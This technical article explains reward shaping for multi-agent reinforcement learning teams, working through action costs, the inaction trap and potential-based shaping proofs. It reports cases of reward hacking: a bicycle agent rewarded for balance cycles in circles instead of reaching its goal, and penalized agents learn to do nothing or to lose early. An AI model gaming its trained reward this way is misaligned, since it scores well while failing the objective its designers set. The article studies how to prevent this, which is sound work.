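# Reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning without losing the mission objective

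## Background: team missions that are scored only as won or lost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, for example as robots searching a building or players on a simulated football pitch. The designers of such a team often care only whether it wins, but a reward that stays at zero until the end gives the team very little to learn from. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training, on top of the reward for the task itself, so that the agents learn faster, but these extra rewards can also lead the team to learn something other than winning.

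### How a single agent learns

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) describes learning as a loop. The environment presents a state, a description of the current situation (positions, fuel, time left). The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

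The agent tries to maximise its return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ = 1 and the only reward is 1 for a win, the expected return is exactly the probability of winning. With any smaller γ, a quick win counts for more than a slow one, which departs slightly from the mission. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives on the 300th action adds only about 0.05 to the return measured from the start.

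Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every action it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random to check whether an action it has neglected is better.

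### Two robots and two doors

Suppose two robots, A and B, stand outside a building. They win only if they enter together and finish searching it. They win 90% of the time if both enter by the north door and 60% of the time if both enter by the south door. If they split up, or if either stays outside until time runs out, they lose.

The standard model for such a situation is the stochastic game, which Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, trace to Shapley's 1953 work. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a discount factor and a reward function for each agent. The next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. In the two-door mission, both robots receive the same reward, 1 or 0, so the game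 is fully cooperative. If the designers also give each robot its own bonus or penalty, the two reward functions differ, and an action that increases A's reward may no longer increase B's.

A best response is a policy that gives one agent the highest return when the others' policies are fixed. If B always heads north, A's best response is to head north too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others. Written out, the policies π₁, …, πₙ form an equilibrium if, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

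Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents.

Both robots going north is an equilibrium. Both going south is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switched doors alone would cut the team's chance of winning from 60% to zero. Both waiting outside forever is another, because neither can win alone and so neither gains by moving. Equilibria can therefore differ greatly in quality, and *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) points out that agents learning independently are not guaranteed to settle into the best one.

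### Why a win-or-lose reward teaches slowly

A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else is called sparse because it is almost always zero. One difficulty is that an untrained team hardly ever wins. Suppose the mission requires each robot to make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A robot choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and two robots that must both succeed do so about once in a trillion. Real missions are easier because many different routes lead to a win, but the robots' chances still multiply together, so a larger team is less likely to win by chance. If the Q-learning estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first win, and until then the agents have no basis for preferring one action over another.

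When the team does win, the reward comes after a long series of actions, and the learner has to work out which of them mattered. This is the temporal part of credit assignment. Lu and colleagues give the example of a soccer player who receives credit or punishment only after a goal. Q-learning is slow at this because the first win changes only the estimate for the last action, since every earlier action led to a state whose estimates were still zero. A second win along the same path changes the estimate for the action before that. On a path of 300 actions, the team has to win this way about 300 times before the first action gets any credit. Other methods spread the reward over the whole episode at once, but a method that credits every action also credits the useless ones. Devlin describes a family of compromises between the two approaches.

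In a team, it is also unclear which agent earned the result. Devlin calls this the structural credit assignment problem. If A finds the right door while B drives in circles and happens to roll through behind it, both receive 1, and B's estimates for driving in circles go up. Similarly, a robot that did everything right receives 0 when its partner fails.

Finally, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose B picks the north door with probability p and otherwise goes south. Going north is worth 0.9p to A, and going south is worth 0.6(1 − p), so north is the better choice only when p is above 0.4. If B's policy drifts from p = 0.5 to p = 0.3, the value of going north falls from 0.45 to 0.27 and A's best response switches to the south door, even though the building has not changed. Devlin and Kudenko describe the environment as appearing non-stationary to the individual agent,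 meaning that the same action in the same state has different consequences from one week of training to the next. An agent can avoid this by learning a separate value for every combination of actions the whole team might take, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size. With five actions each, two robots have 25 combinations and ten robots have almost ten million.

### Shaping rewards, action costs and the mission objective

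A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designers add during training to guide learning. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) describes it as a reward for making progress toward a good solution, in contrast to the natural reward of a problem, which for a game is usually a win or a loss. The agent learns to maximise the shaped reward, which is the sum of the mission reward and the shaping reward.

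An action cost is a shaping reward that subtracts a fixed amount each time an agent takes a given action, such as moving or firing. It gives feedback at every step, even in episodes the team loses.

The mission objective is what the designers want the team to achieve, here the probability of winning, and it stays the same whatever they add to the reward. The shaped return can rank policies differently from the mission objective. Suppose each robot receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, minus 0.001 for each move it makes, with no discounting. A team that always wins, using 300 moves per robot, gets a return of 0.7 per robot. A team that wins 80% of the time, using only 50 moves per robot, gets an average of 0.75. Training on the shaped reward therefore favours the team that wins less often.

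### Shaping before 1999

The idea of shaping comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards successive approximations to the desired behaviour. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) presents a computational model of this training process and its use on a mobile robot, which learned several distinct tasks from one set of innate behaviours. An early use of shaping in reinforcement learning was in 1992, when, according to Lu and colleagues, Gullapalli and Barto trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard.

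In the most informative early study for teams, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994), groups of up to four small wheeled robots learned to forage by finding pucks and carrying them to a home region. The robots learned which of four ready-made behaviours (wandering, homing, dispersing, resting) to use in each of 16 conditions, but not how to drive or grip. The conditions were defined by whether the robot had a puck, was at home, had another robot nearby and was in the "night" part of its daily cycle. Even this small problem was hard with a single reward. Matarić compared three schemes, ran twenty 15-minute trials of each, and scored them by how much of a hand-derived correct policy the robots had learned.

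| What the robots received | Learning algorithm | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, for dropping a puck at home | Q-learning | At most one third |
| Rewards and penalties for several events, such as grasping a puck or dropping it in the wrong place | Running total of rewards | At least one half |
| The same, plus continuous feedback on progress | Running total of rewards | At least two thirds |

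The continuous feedback came from what Matarić called progress estimators. One rewarded a robot carrying a puck for getting closer to home and punished it for getting farther away. The other rewarded a robot for moving away from a nearby robot. They also ended any behaviour that was not making progress.

The second scheme changed the algorithm as well as the reward, so comparing it with the first does not isolate the effect of the extra rewards. Comparing the second and third schemes is cleaner, though the third added the ability to interrupt a behaviour along with the feedback. The robots were slower to learn what to do while searching for pucks, where no estimator measured their progress, which is consistent with feedback being what mattered. Learning also slowed as more robots learned at the same time, again most noticeably where there was no estimator. However, Matarić had chosen subgoals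 that all served the delivery of pucks, so the experiment did not test what happens when a subgoal conflicts with delivery.

Devlin recounts a 1998 example in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for staying balanced, and it collected more reward by cycling in circles than by riding to its destination. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the trained reward while doing worse on the mission objective. A year later, one type of shaping reward, potential-based shaping, was first proven to leave a single agent's best policy unchanged.

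### Three questions to ask of a shaping reward

Anyone who adds a shaping reward to a team mission needs to know three things about it:

1. Does it speed up learning?
2. Does it change which policies are best?
3. Does it change which of several equilibria the team reaches?

The last two are easy to confuse, but the two-door example shows the difference. Suppose the designers give each robot a bonus of 1 for entering by the south door, whether or not its partner does too. A robot whose partner goes north now gets 1 for going south alone, compared with an expected 0.9 for following it north. Entering together by the north door is no longer an equilibrium, so the bonus has changed the solution of the game.

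If the bonus is instead 0.2, going north together is still an equilibrium and still the best joint policy, worth 0.9 to each robot against 0.8 for going south together. But suppose the two robots are untrained and each picks a door by coin toss. Without the bonus, north is worth 0.45 to each robot and south 0.30, so learning starts off towards the north door. With the bonus, south is worth 0.50, so learning starts off towards the south door. The team may settle there and win 60% of its missions instead of 90%.

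These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Whether a shaping reward changes the best policies depends only on the game's rules and rewards, so a proof can settle it for every game of a given type. In a game as small as the two doors, arithmetic is enough. How fast the team learns also depends on things like the learning algorithm, the amount of random exploration and the quality of the designers' hints, so it has to be measured by experiment. Experiments are also needed to find which equilibrium the team reaches. Devlin and Kudenko used both methods in one paper. They proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged, then showed by experiment that it can still change the joint policy on which the agents converge.

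Experiments cover only the games and algorithms that someone has tried. In a large mission, where nobody knows the best policy, they can measure how often the team wins but not how often it would win with the best policy.

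## Calculation: how a cost on actions speeds learning and when it changes the goal

An action cost is one of the easiest shaping rewards to design because designers only have to choose its size and don't need to know how to win the mission. In small cases, arithmetic is enough to show why the cost speeds up learning and when it changes the team's goal.

### Why a penalty on every step speeds up learning

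*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studies how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal when it starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. Earlier work had concluded that this time could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper shows that a simple change to the rewards, or to the starting estimates, prevents this exponential growth.

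Koenig (1997) describes the two reward schemes in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. Under the goal reward, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Under the action penalty, it receives −1 for every action until it reaches the goal, where the episode ends. Both schemes make the shortest route the best policy, although the goal reward does so only with a discount factor below 1.

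The two schemes differ most before the first success. Suppose all the Q-learning estimates start at zero and the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. Under the goal reward, the estimates stay at zero until the first success, so the agent wanders at random until then. Under the action penalty, the agent's estimate for turning left at a junction falls below zero the first time it turns left there, while its estimate for turning right is still zero. The next time it reaches that junction, it turns right.

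The saving can be very large. Suppose a robot has to pass 20 doors, each with one button that opens the door and one that sends the robot back to the start. If it presses buttons at random, it needs about 2.1 million presses on average. Koenig proves that with the action penalty, the number of actions needed grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. This example has 21 states, and 21³ is 9,261, though the proof limits only the rate of growth and doesn't give an exact count. The difference in growth rates matters more as doors are added. With 40 doors, random pressing takes about two trillion presses on average, while 41³ is 68,921. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, add that no method that starts without knowledge of its environment can improve on cubic growth in the worst case, though building a map saves many steps in some environments.

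The penalty has this effect because estimates of zero are too optimistic when every step costs something. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, give the exact condition. An agent that receives a reward r at every step forever has a return of r/(1 − γ). If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first correction to an action that doesn't reach the goal gives

Q₀ + α(1 − γ)[r/(1 − γ) − Q₀]

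If the initial estimate Q₀ is above r/(1 − γ), trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. Below that threshold, trying an action raises its estimate, so the agent keeps repeating actions it has already tried. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the threshold is −10, so starting the estimates at zero leads to thorough exploration.

Designers can therefore get the same exploration without a cost on actions by starting the estimates high. Koenig shows that Q-learning with the goal reward has the same cubic bound if every estimate starts at 1. In a simulated maze, Matignon and colleagues found that higher starting estimates helped a mouse find the cheese sooner in the first trials, although it then kept exploring longer than it needed to. Starting estimates leave the reward unchanged, and their influence fades as the agent gains experience.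 However, they are easier to set in a table than in a neural network, which has no separate entry for each state.

These proofs cover a single agent in an environment where an action always has the same result. Koenig warns that when results depend on chance, a run of bad luck can push the estimate for a good action too low, and an agent that always picks the highest estimate may then never try it again. In a team, the results of an agent's actions also change as its partners learn, so the proofs are a reason to expect faster learning there but not a guarantee of it.

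Single-agent experiments show the same effect in less idealized settings. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether returning a car to its start at random times helped it learn MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a penalty of 1 per step, the frequency of these resets made little difference, even in a version where the goal was harder to find. The paper's explanation is that the penalty gives feedback on every step, so exploration no longer holds back learning.

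*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a more selective penalty to agents built on language models. The agent loses reward whenever an observation repeats within an episode. If every failed command returns the same error message, the agent loses reward for each failure after the first, whichever command caused it. It therefore learns to avoid commands that fail, including ones it has not yet tried. This reasoning applies when a failed command changes nothing in the environment.

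### How a penalty separates good actions from bad ones

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared reward schemes by their action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. A wide gap makes it easier for a learner to tell the two apart when its estimates contain errors. They tested the schemes on a line of 60 states, with the agent starting at the left end, the goal at the right end and a discount factor of 0.95.

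The gap is narrowest at the starting point, 59 steps from the goal. If moving left there leaves the agent where it is, the mistake costs one step of delay:

- With the goal reward, the gap is γ⁵⁹ − γ⁶⁰, or about 0.0024.
- With the action penalty, the gap is γ⁵⁹, or about 0.0485.
- With both together, the gap is the sum of the two, or about 0.0509.

Q-learning learned faster with the action penalty, and with the combination, than with the goal reward alone. The wider gap can't fully explain this. A goal reward of 20 would also produce a gap of 0.0485, but it would not change the choices of a Q-learner whose estimates start at zero, because it would multiply all the estimates by 20. A wider gap helps when the errors in the estimates have a fixed size. On a line where moves are deterministic, the penalty's effect on exploration matters more.

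Adding more feedback doesn't always help either. When Sowerby and colleagues reduced the penalty from 1 to 0.7 at every third state to mark progress along the line, the agent learned more slowly than with the plain combination. They also generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world, and only 5,000 made the intended policy the best.

### When a cost changes the preferred plan

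Suppose a team can choose between two plans. Plan A wins 90% of the time and uses 12 shots. Plan B wins 70% of the time and uses 4 shots. With a reward of 1 for a win, a cost of c per shot and no discounting, plan A has an expected return of 0.9 − 12c and plan B has 0.7 − 4c. The two are equal when

c = (0.9 − 0.7)/(12 − 4) = 0.2/8 = 0.025

Above that price, training favours the plan that wins less often.

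| Cost per shot | Plan A | Plan B | Doing nothing | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | Plan A |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0 | Plan A |
| 0.025 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Plans A and B |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0 | Plan B |
| 0.20 | −1.50 | −0.10 | 0 | Doing nothing |

The threshold depends on every plan available to the team, including plans the designers have not thought of, so they can't establish a safe cost by checking a few plans. Suppose a plan C wins 88% of the time with 9 shots. It overtakes plan A once a shot costs more than 0.02/3, or about 0.0067. At a cost of 0.01, which looked safe with two plans, plan C now scores 0.79 and plan A scores 0.78. Switching to plan C lowers the team's probability of winning by only two percentage points.

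The effect of a cost depends on its size relative to the reward for succeeding. If a win is worth 10 instead of 1, the threshold between plans A and B rises from 0.025 to 0.25. *Scaling Up without Fading Out* (2025) trains simulated drones with a reward for reaching the goal and a relatively small movement cost to discourage aimless flying. Flying the width of the grid costs 0.1 and scanning a new target earns 10, so a drone could cross the grid 100 times before its movement costs cancelled out a single scan. The cost can help the drone choose between two routes to the same targets, but it gives the drone little reason to skip a target.

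### How a small cost can trap a beginner

The threshold of 0.025 comes from comparing two plans that a trained team could carry out, but an untrained team hasn't discovered either. Suppose an untrained team wins 5% of the time and fires 12 shots per episode, with a penalty of 0.01 per shot. Its expected return is 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing.

The team can reach inaction gradually. If firing half as often also halves its chance of winning, its return rises from −0.07 to −0.035, and each further reduction raises it a little more. Once the team has stopped firing, it no longer wins by accident, so it can't discover that plan A would score 0.78. This is the inaction trap, a learned policy that avoids action costs by doing nothing and so gives up the mission.

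At a cost of 0.01 per shot, firing 12 shots is worthwhile only if the team wins more than 12% of the time. For a team that wins once in a thousand episodes, the cost must be below about 0.00008 per shot, which is 300 times smaller than the threshold between plans A and B.

A penalty for losing helps, but not enough to make acting worthwhile for the beginner. Suppose a loss scores −1, and a team that does nothing until time runs out also loses. The beginner's return is now 0.05 − 0.95 − 0.12 = −1.02, against −1 for doing nothing. The penalty doubles the difference between winning and losing, which lowers the break-even winning rate from 12% to 6%, but the beginner wins only 5% of the time.

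Li and Shi (2026) use the term "inaction trap" in *RLVP*, their paper on language-model agents. When they trained agents with a penalty and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. Agents that also received the task reward remained active, and Li and Shi recommend keeping that reward as the main reason to act. They report only the general pattern because the results varied widely with larger models. A beginner that never wins is in much the same position as an agent trained on penalties alone, because it gets no reward for winning whatever it does.

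*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a controlled single-agent experiment that produced the trap. The agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so it could find the way by trial and error if it remembered its mistakes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the end. In a second version, it also received a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path.

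An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best route is the same in both versions. Even an agent that makes 20 wrong steps while searching loses only 0.16 from a success worth 1. Yet the penalty stopped the agents from learning. Five types of neural network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes without the penalty and in none with it, averaged over ten training runs each. The penalized agents kept to squares they already knew were safe until the 128-step limit ended the episode.

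Malegaonkar and colleagues also penalized moves in a different environment and found no such collapse. They attribute this to the agent having nowhere to stay without a penalty. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because three of the five networks were already scoring no better than chance there, so their scores had little room to fall. Still, the explanation fits the earlier proofs. In Koenig's action-penalty scheme, every action is penalized and only the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't reduce its total penalty by staying away from the goal.

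In the invisible-path task, the agents recovered when they received one of two bonuses for reaching unfamiliar observations. The two best networks then succeeded 55% to 59% of the time despite the penalty on actions, about as often as with the bonus and no penalty. One of the bonuses was about a third the size of the penalty per step, so a bonus could restore exploration even when it was smaller than the penalty. Neither bonus has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

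### When a quick loss beats a long fight

Penalizing each time step instead of each action removes the advantage of doing nothing, because an idle team also incurs the penalty. But if a loss ends the episode, the team can also reduce its total penalty by losing early.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and each time step carries a penalty of 0.01. A long fight lasts 200 steps and gives the team a 60% chance of winning, so its expected return is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. If the team charges in and loses after 10 steps, its return is −0.1. Even a certain win after 200 steps would return only −1.0. The penalty must be below 0.6/190, or about 0.003 per step, for the long fight to have a higher expected return than the quick loss.

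Discounting limits the total cost but doesn't remove the problem. With a cost of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, fighting forever has a return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Matignon and colleagues show that an agent seeks out an end state if the reward there is above this number and avoids it if the reward is below. They derived the rule for goals, but the same arithmetic applies to a defeat. The agent therefore prefers a loss that scores 0, or even −0.5, to an endless fight.

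The designers can instead penalize a losing team for the time left in the episode. If the limit is 300 steps, every loss then carries a total penalty of 3.0, however early it comes. The long fight carries a penalty of 2.0 in the 60% of cases where the team wins and 3.0 in the rest, so its expected return is 0.6 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −1.8. This is higher than the −3.0 from losing early, so the team no longer gains by doing that. A quick win still has a higher return than a slow one.

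### Five agents that must all advance

Suppose five agents win only if all of them advance. Each agent receives the full reward of 1 for a win and loses 0.1 if it advances. If all five advance, each gets 0.9, the best possible result.

Now suppose that the agents are untrained and each advances half the time. For any one agent, the chance that the other four all advance is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Advancing is therefore worth 0.0625 − 0.1 = −0.0375 and staying put is worth 0, so the best response is to stay put. As the agents learn this, each advances less often, which lowers the value of advancing for the others. If they advance 40% of the time, that value falls to about −0.074.

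If each teammate advances with probability q, advancing is worthwhile only when q⁴ is above 0.1, or q is above about 0.56. This threshold rises as the team grows.

| Team size | Chance that all teammates advance, if each does so half the time | How often each teammate must advance for a cost of 0.1 to be worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | More than 10% of the time |
| 5 | 0.0625 | More than 56% of the time |
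| 10 | 0.002 | More than 77% of the time |
| 20 | 0.000002 | More than 89% of the time |

The cost also changes the equilibrium in which nobody advances. Without it, an agent that advances alone gets 0, the same as if it had stayed put. This tie makes the equilibrium weak, so agents can drift away from it without losing anything. With the cost, an agent that advances alone gets −0.1 instead of the 0 it would get by staying put. The equilibrium is now strict, and learning pushes agents back towards it.

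With the cost, advancing together is still an equilibrium and the best joint policy. A designer who checks the game's solutions could therefore accept this cost, even though a team whose agents start by choosing each action with equal probability will learn to do nothing.

Part of the problem is that each agent bears the full cost of its own advance but counts only its own share of the benefit. At q = 0.5, one agent advancing adds 0.0625 to the expected reward of each of the five agents, or 0.3125 in total, at a cost of 0.1, so the team gains overall but the agent that advances loses. If the designers divide every cost equally among the five agents, the agent's own share of the cost of advancing falls to 0.02, and its net gain from advancing at q = 0.5 becomes 0.0425. Each agent still gets 0.9 when they all advance, but untrained agents now have a reason to do so. Sharing the cost does not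 remove the trap entirely, because advancing still lowers an agent's expected reward when q is below about 0.38.

### Costs that belong to the mission and costs used as hints

Some action costs reflect something the designers care about. If the team will need its ammunition for a later mission, saving it is part of the mission objective, and each shot should have a cost during training equal to its real value. Designers who would accept a drop from 90% to 70% in the chance of winning to save eight shots value each shot at 0.025 or more. If the real value is 0.03, plan B is the right choice.

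If the designers care only about winning and added the cost to speed up learning, the same choice is a failure. The training data look identical in both cases, so the designers have to decide what the cost is for before they judge the result. If it is only meant to speed up learning, they should compare policies by how often they win. If it reflects what the ammunition is actually worth to them, they should compare policies by the chance of winning minus the value of the ammunition used.

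A cost can also be part real and part hint. Suppose a shot really costs the mission 0.01 and the designers add 0.02 as a hint. The team trains with a cost of 0.03 and learns plan B, although plan A is better at the real cost, scoring 0.78 to plan B's 0.66.

*Planning or Learning* (2026), a study of machine maintenance, multiplies the cost of a failure during training to encourage the agent to avoid failures, but always evaluates the agent at the original costs. It also forbids doing nothing whenever a working bearing has less than 25% of its estimated life left. With a rule like this, designers don't have to find a reward that makes acting worthwhile, but they do have to know when inaction is wrong.

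Some requirements are limits that the team must meet and may not trade against anything else. Designers can handle these with a Lagrangian penalty, whose size the training process adjusts according to how far the agents are from meeting the requirement. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) tested this on a team that had to collect data and then move to assigned final positions. Over 30 training runs per method, agents with the Lagrangian penalty finished in about 18 steps on average, while agents with a large fixed penalty for failing needed about 106. The fixed penalty may have done worse because a large, frequent penalty hides the smaller differences between good and bad routes. Agents trained without the final-position requirement learned fastest at first but ended up needing about 28 steps.

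## Proofs: which shaping rewards leave the solutions unchanged

With a penalty of 0.01 per shot, plan C scores higher than plan A because it uses fewer shots, even though it wins slightly less often. Designers can prevent such changes in ranking by using a shaping reward that changes the return of every possible plan by the same amount. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to build such rewards with potential-based shaping.

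### How a potential removes the reward for going in circles

Klassen's lecture slides on the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal to its right. Every move earns −1, except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designers add 3 for every move towards the goal. A move to the right and back now earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect more by riding back and forth forever than by finishing. If the designers also subtract 3 for every move away from the goal, a round trip earns −2, as it did without shaping.

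Potential-based shaping applies the same idea to any set of states. The designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is meant to reflect how promising the state is. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent uses for learning. In the bicycle example, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right. In a team mission, the potential could be the number of rooms the team has searched or a rough estimate of its chance of winning. The designers are free to choose these numbers, and bad choices don't invalidate the proof, but the potential should be zero once the episode is over.

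### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first state and the last, which leaves

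γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Since the final potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term goes to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the start state has a potential of 2. One route passes through a state with a potential of 5 and then ends. Its shaping rewards are 2.5 and −5, which add up to 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 after discounting. A longer route passes through states with potentials of 1 and 4 before it ends. Its discounted shaping rewards are −1.1, 2.34 and −3.24, which also add up to −2.

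The agent's choices can't affect where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking of policies. A policy whose shaped return is 0.05 below the best is also 0.05 below the best on the mission reward. Klassen notes that potential-based shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too, which matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

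Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result using Q-values, the returns an agent can expect from each action. They subtracted Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q*, the best Q-values in the original task, and got the corresponding equation for the shaped task. The best Q-values in the shaped task are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

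This also suggests setting the potential Φ(s) to the best return available from s. The best return in the shaped task is then zero everywhere, so the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions. In a mission scored as won or lost, without discounting, this ideal potential is the probability of winning from each state with the best play. A move that cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 gets an immediate shaping reward of −0.3. Lu and colleagues point out that designers can't calculate this potential without a model of the environment, so they have to approximate it. Ng, Harada and Russell did so in a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the best return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

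### What it means that the potential form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward doesn't have the potential form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all of them.

Lu and colleagues use the same argument for games, with only three states. In state 1, an agent can go straight to state 3, where the episode ends, or take a detour through state 2. Let Δ be the difference in shaping reward between the two routes:

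Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3)

With potential-based shaping, both routes receive −Φ(1), so Δ is zero. With any other shaping reward, Δ is nonzero for some states. Suppose the mission reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without shaping, and the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. If Δ is negative, the detour is better without shaping, and the direct route is better with it.

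A plain bonus of 0.2 for passing through state 2 misleads the agent if, without the bonus, the direct route is worth 0.1 more than the detour, but it does no harm if the direct route is worth 1 more. The necessity result is therefore about what designers can guarantee without knowing the environment. If they know it, they may be able to check that a simpler bonus is small enough.

A shaping reward can leave the best policy unchanged without having the potential form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding the mission reward a second time. This doesn't contradict the necessity result, because the added reward depends on the mission reward. The three-state argument instead fixes the shaping reward first, then chooses a mission for which it changes the best policy.

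### Extending the proof to a team

Devlin and Kudenko extended the cancelling-sum argument to stochastic games in 2011. Whatever sequence of states the team passes through, agent i's shaping rewards add up to −Φᵢ(s₀), where Φᵢ is its own potential. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping therefore changes the return of each of agent i's policies by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. Since this holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

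The argument treats each agent separately, so designers can shape any number of agents and give each a different potential. The result holds whether the agents cooperate or compete. Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result and also proved the converse. In their version of the three-state game, only one agent's action affects the outcome, so a shaping reward that can mislead a single agent can also change the equilibria of a game.

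In the two-door mission, a plain bonus of 1 for entering by the south door removed the better equilibrium, in which both robots go north. The designers can make the bonus potential-based by giving a robot a potential of 1 while it is inside after entering by the south door, and 0 at all other times, including after the episode. With no discounting, the robot then gains 1 when it enters by that door and loses 1 when the episode ends. If its partner goes north, going south is now worth 1 − 1 = 0 and going north too is worth 0.9, so going north together is an equilibrium again.

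Potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. Both robots waiting outside forever was an equilibrium before shaping, and it still is. When a team has several equilibria, the ideal potential is also less clear, because the return from a state depends on which equilibrium the agents play. A potential based on the 60% chance of winning through the south door gives different guidance from one based on the 90% chance through the north door.

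Devlin and Kudenko proved their result for agents that see the full state, which is rare in real missions. They argue that it should also hold if each potential depends on what an agent observes. The sum does cancel in the same way, whether the potentials come from states or observations.

### Why shaping acts only through exploration

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning even though it doesn't change the value of any policy relative to another. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how by comparing two Q-learners. Learner 1 receives the shaping reward and starts all its estimates at zero. Learner 2 receives no shaping reward, but starts its estimate for every action in state s at Φ(s).

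Suppose both have the same experiences. Their estimates then always differ by exactly the potential:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s)

This is true at the start. If it is true before an update, learner 2 corrects its estimate by α times

r + γ max[Q₁(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which rearranges to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a)

Learner 1 makes the same correction with the shaping reward, so the difference between the two estimates remains Φ(s).

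The difference is also the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, for example by usually taking the highest one and occasionally picking at random. Adding the same number to all of those estimates doesn't affect how such a learner chooses, so both learners choose each action with the same probability. If they see the same outcomes, they behave identically throughout training.

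Suppose an agent stands at a junction with a potential of 0.5. The state to the left has a potential of 0.2, and the state to the right has 0.8. With no discounting and α = 0.5, learner 2 starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both directions. After it tries each once, its estimates are 0.35 for left and 0.65 for right. Learner 1's estimates start at zero and become −0.15 and 0.15. Both learners now prefer right by 0.3. If left is actually better, further experience will correct both sets of estimates.

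For a Q-learner, potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as a choice of initial Q-values. It influences which actions the agent tries first, and so what experience it collects, but it doesn't change the value of that experience. Wiewiora concludes that for small problems, designers might as well initialize the Q-table with the potential and leave the reward alone.

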